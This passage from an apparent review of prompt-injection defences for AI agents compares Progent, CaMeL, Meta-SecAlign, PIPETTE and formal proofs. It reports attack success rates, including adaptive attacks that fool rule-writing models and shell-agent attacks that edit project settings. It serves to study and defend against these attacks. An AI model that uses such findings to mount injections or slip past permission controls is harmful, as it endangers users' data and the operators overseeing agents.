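| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
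| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording meant to make the injected instruction look safe to the model writing the rules also made it less forceful to the assistant. But an attacker could use whichever attack worked better in each suite, which would give an average success rate of 4.8%.

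The result is hard to generalise because the model was weak. Qwen2.5-7B ignored every injection in the Workspace suite even without a defence, so that suite provides no evidence about Progent. A more capable assistant might carry out attacks that this one could not complete, and a more capable rule-writing model might be either harder or easier to mislead. Slack also had only 40 cases, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to fewer than three successful attacks per run. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases with the model's randomness set to zero, so they do not show how Progent would perform on other tasks.

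A result from one attack template is even weaker evidence about the best attack available. The researchers did not revise the template after it failed or improve it with an automated search. They also did not try attacks that need only the permissions Progent has already granted, such as adding a recipient to an email the user requested. Progent's developers had reported success rates of 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, so the results are consistent, but both tests mainly targeted the model that updates the rules.

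*AutoDojo* (2026) tested automatically optimised attacks against Progent, CaMeL and Drift, another system that plans and checks tool calls. For Progent and Drift, it optimised the attacks against a different helper model from the one in the final test, so its success rates for these two are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve by optimising attacks against the real system.

Besides the lost utility, Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task in the June test.

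### When the only tool is a command shell

Progent and CaMeL, two controls that operate outside the model, gave no measurable protection when *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues) tested them in October 2026 on agents whose only tool was a command shell. The agents used the shell for everything from editing files to contacting websites. *INFUSE* adapted both defences to this setting and tested each on five models, with 200 combinations of task and attack per model. It also ran the same combinations without a defence.

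| Attack success | No defence | CaMeL-style control | Progent adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the 95% confidence interval overlapped the one for the undefended agent. In the tenth, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1% with the Progent adaptation. With 200 cases, most intervals extend about seven percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it would have detected a drop to almost zero like the one Progent's developers reported on AgentDojo.

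The two results are compatible because the controls were different. Progent normally checks a named tool and its arguments, such as an email tool and a list of recipients. A shell command is free text, so Nguyen and colleagues had to break it into parts and compare those with what the task seemed to allow. Their CaMeL-style control fixed a policy from the user's request, as CaMeL does, but lacked CaMeL's interpreter and its separate model for reading untrusted text. The model that chose the commands could still read the attack text.

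The attacks may also have been harder to block because some were meant to make the agent change a setting or version number in a project file, and a legitimate coding task may need the same kind of edit. In AgentDojo, the attacker more often needs a tool or recipient that the user's task does not.

The scoring also differed. AgentDojo's code checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. In *INFUSE*, a language model read the agent's reasoning and commands, and was instructed to count the agent as compromised if it adopted the attacker's goal, even partially. A control that blocked the harmful command might therefore get no credit. In the risk formula, this score is closer to $f$, the chance that the model follows the injection, than to $f \times a$, which includes whether a harmful action is available.

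On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 1.7%. This supports the earlier AgentDojo results but does not show that the same design works in a shell. Flowsh targets the shell problem more directly by monitoring each command while it runs.

Other defences appeared to do better in *INFUSE*, but its attacks did not adapt to them. Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, repeatedly telling the model to follow only the user's request reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Using attacks that did adapt, Nasr and colleagues defeated both Meta-SecAlign and prompt defences similar to the repeated instruction.

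Nguyen and colleagues also repeated 456 successful attacks on the shell agent against Claude Code and Codex CLI, which have several structured tools. Only 22% succeeded again. This is weak evidence that more tools make an agent safer, because these products also differ from the shell agent in their instructions and other features. Some decline was also likely in any new system, because the attacks were chosen for having worked on the shell agent.

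### Why more training attacks can give a weaker defence

Developers often use automated tools to find successful attacks, then train a model to resist them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes the model safer. Zorz (2026) reported the study in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, for the news site Help Net Security.

The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both on 40 AgentDojo cases with three unfamiliar types of attack. The most successful type worked in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and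 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

This means that the larger collection protected the model less than the smaller one did, not that training made the model worse than no training. The difference was only eight cases, 19 against 11, and chance could explain it (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.1). The larger collection did worse in three of four comparisons across two models and two training methods, but the other three differences were only one or two cases each. The study is some evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer model, and weaker evidence that it makes a model less safe.

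He and colleagues think repetition is part of the reason. An attack tool that finds one successful strategy can reword it thousands of times, and training on all the versions may fix only one weakness. They grouped the attacks by strategy and measured how well each collection accounted for an unfamiliar set. The results for both stopped improving early. However, a language model did the grading, and they had not checked its scores against human judgements.

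They then built PIPETTE, whose attack tool earns an extra reward for finding a new strategy. It collected 8,299 attacks, even more than PISmith, but the same training on them reduced the worst attack success rate to 20.0%. The collections also differed in other ways, so variety may not account for the whole improvement.

The complete system also trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. With about 250 attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases across three models. Before the extra training, the rate on GPT-OSS-20B, the most vulnerable of the three, was 92.5%. The models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The attackers revised their text but had no instructions about how PIPETTE worked, and they used a model with only four billion parameters, so stronger attackers would probably do better.

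### Proofs and worst-case tests

A proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has written yet. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned from the imaginary version. A calendar assistant may therefore send its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, if that is its job, but it may not add a password.

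Dongol proves that a plan-then-execute agent meets this standard if, before the model first reads untrusted text, the program permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. If the program withdraws them later, the model can act on the attack before they are gone. The machine-checked proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the secret doesn't affect when the model obeys.

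The office assistant could not complete the supplier task under this rule, because the task requires sending an email after reading an outsider's invitation. User approval could allow the email, but if the user approves the email tool without specifying a message, an injected call can use up that approval and send private data. If the user instead approves an exact message, the contents of the emails leak nothing extra, although an attacker who can time the emails precisely may still learn something.

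The proof covers leaks but not other harm, such as deleting a file. It also excludes poisoned tool descriptions, multi-agent systems, and agents whose model chooses every call, so it does not apply to most of the orchestrators described earlier.

The worst-case test of Flowsh is a more practical alternative. In this test, the attacker already controls everything the model writes, so better wording can't strengthen the attack. But the test covered only the harmful actions the researchers chose, and an attacker might find others.

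### The defences compared

The two defences that rely on the model have failed the hardest tests, but only they can do much about a misleading summary. The other three limit what a misled model can do, which matters far more in the office assistant. The last two columns of the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost | Strongest test so far | Value for the summariser | Value for the office assistant |
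|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | Many familiar attacks | Attacks adapted to the prompt | Low, but utility can fall | Over 95% of adaptive attacks succeeded against two defences (Nasr and colleagues) | Some | Some, but no limit on the damage |
| Model-level training | Familiar attacks through any tool | Unfamiliar strategies | Training, and sometimes lower utility | 96% of adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign (Nasr and colleagues) | The most of the five | Moderate, but no limit on the damage |
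| Permission scoping | Calls that the rules forbid | Harm through permitted calls | Writing rules, extra model calls and lower utility | Optimised attacks (*AutoDojo*); 2.6% success for one hand-written attack (Narisetty and colleagues) | Little | High if the rules cover arguments |
| Isolation | Untrusted text adding steps to a plan | False values in planned steps | About twice the time in IsolateGPT with several applications | Proof for fixed plans that also withdraw tools (Dongol) | Little, because its design already isolates the page | High for predictable tasks |
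| Data tracking | Untrusted or private data reaching the wrong action | Wrong labels, indirect leaks and misleading text | Blocked tasks, and nearly three times as many tokens in CaMeL | No successes in 40 runs with the model assumed hostile (Flowsh) | Little, because a fixed rule is enough | High when a task mixes private and outside data |
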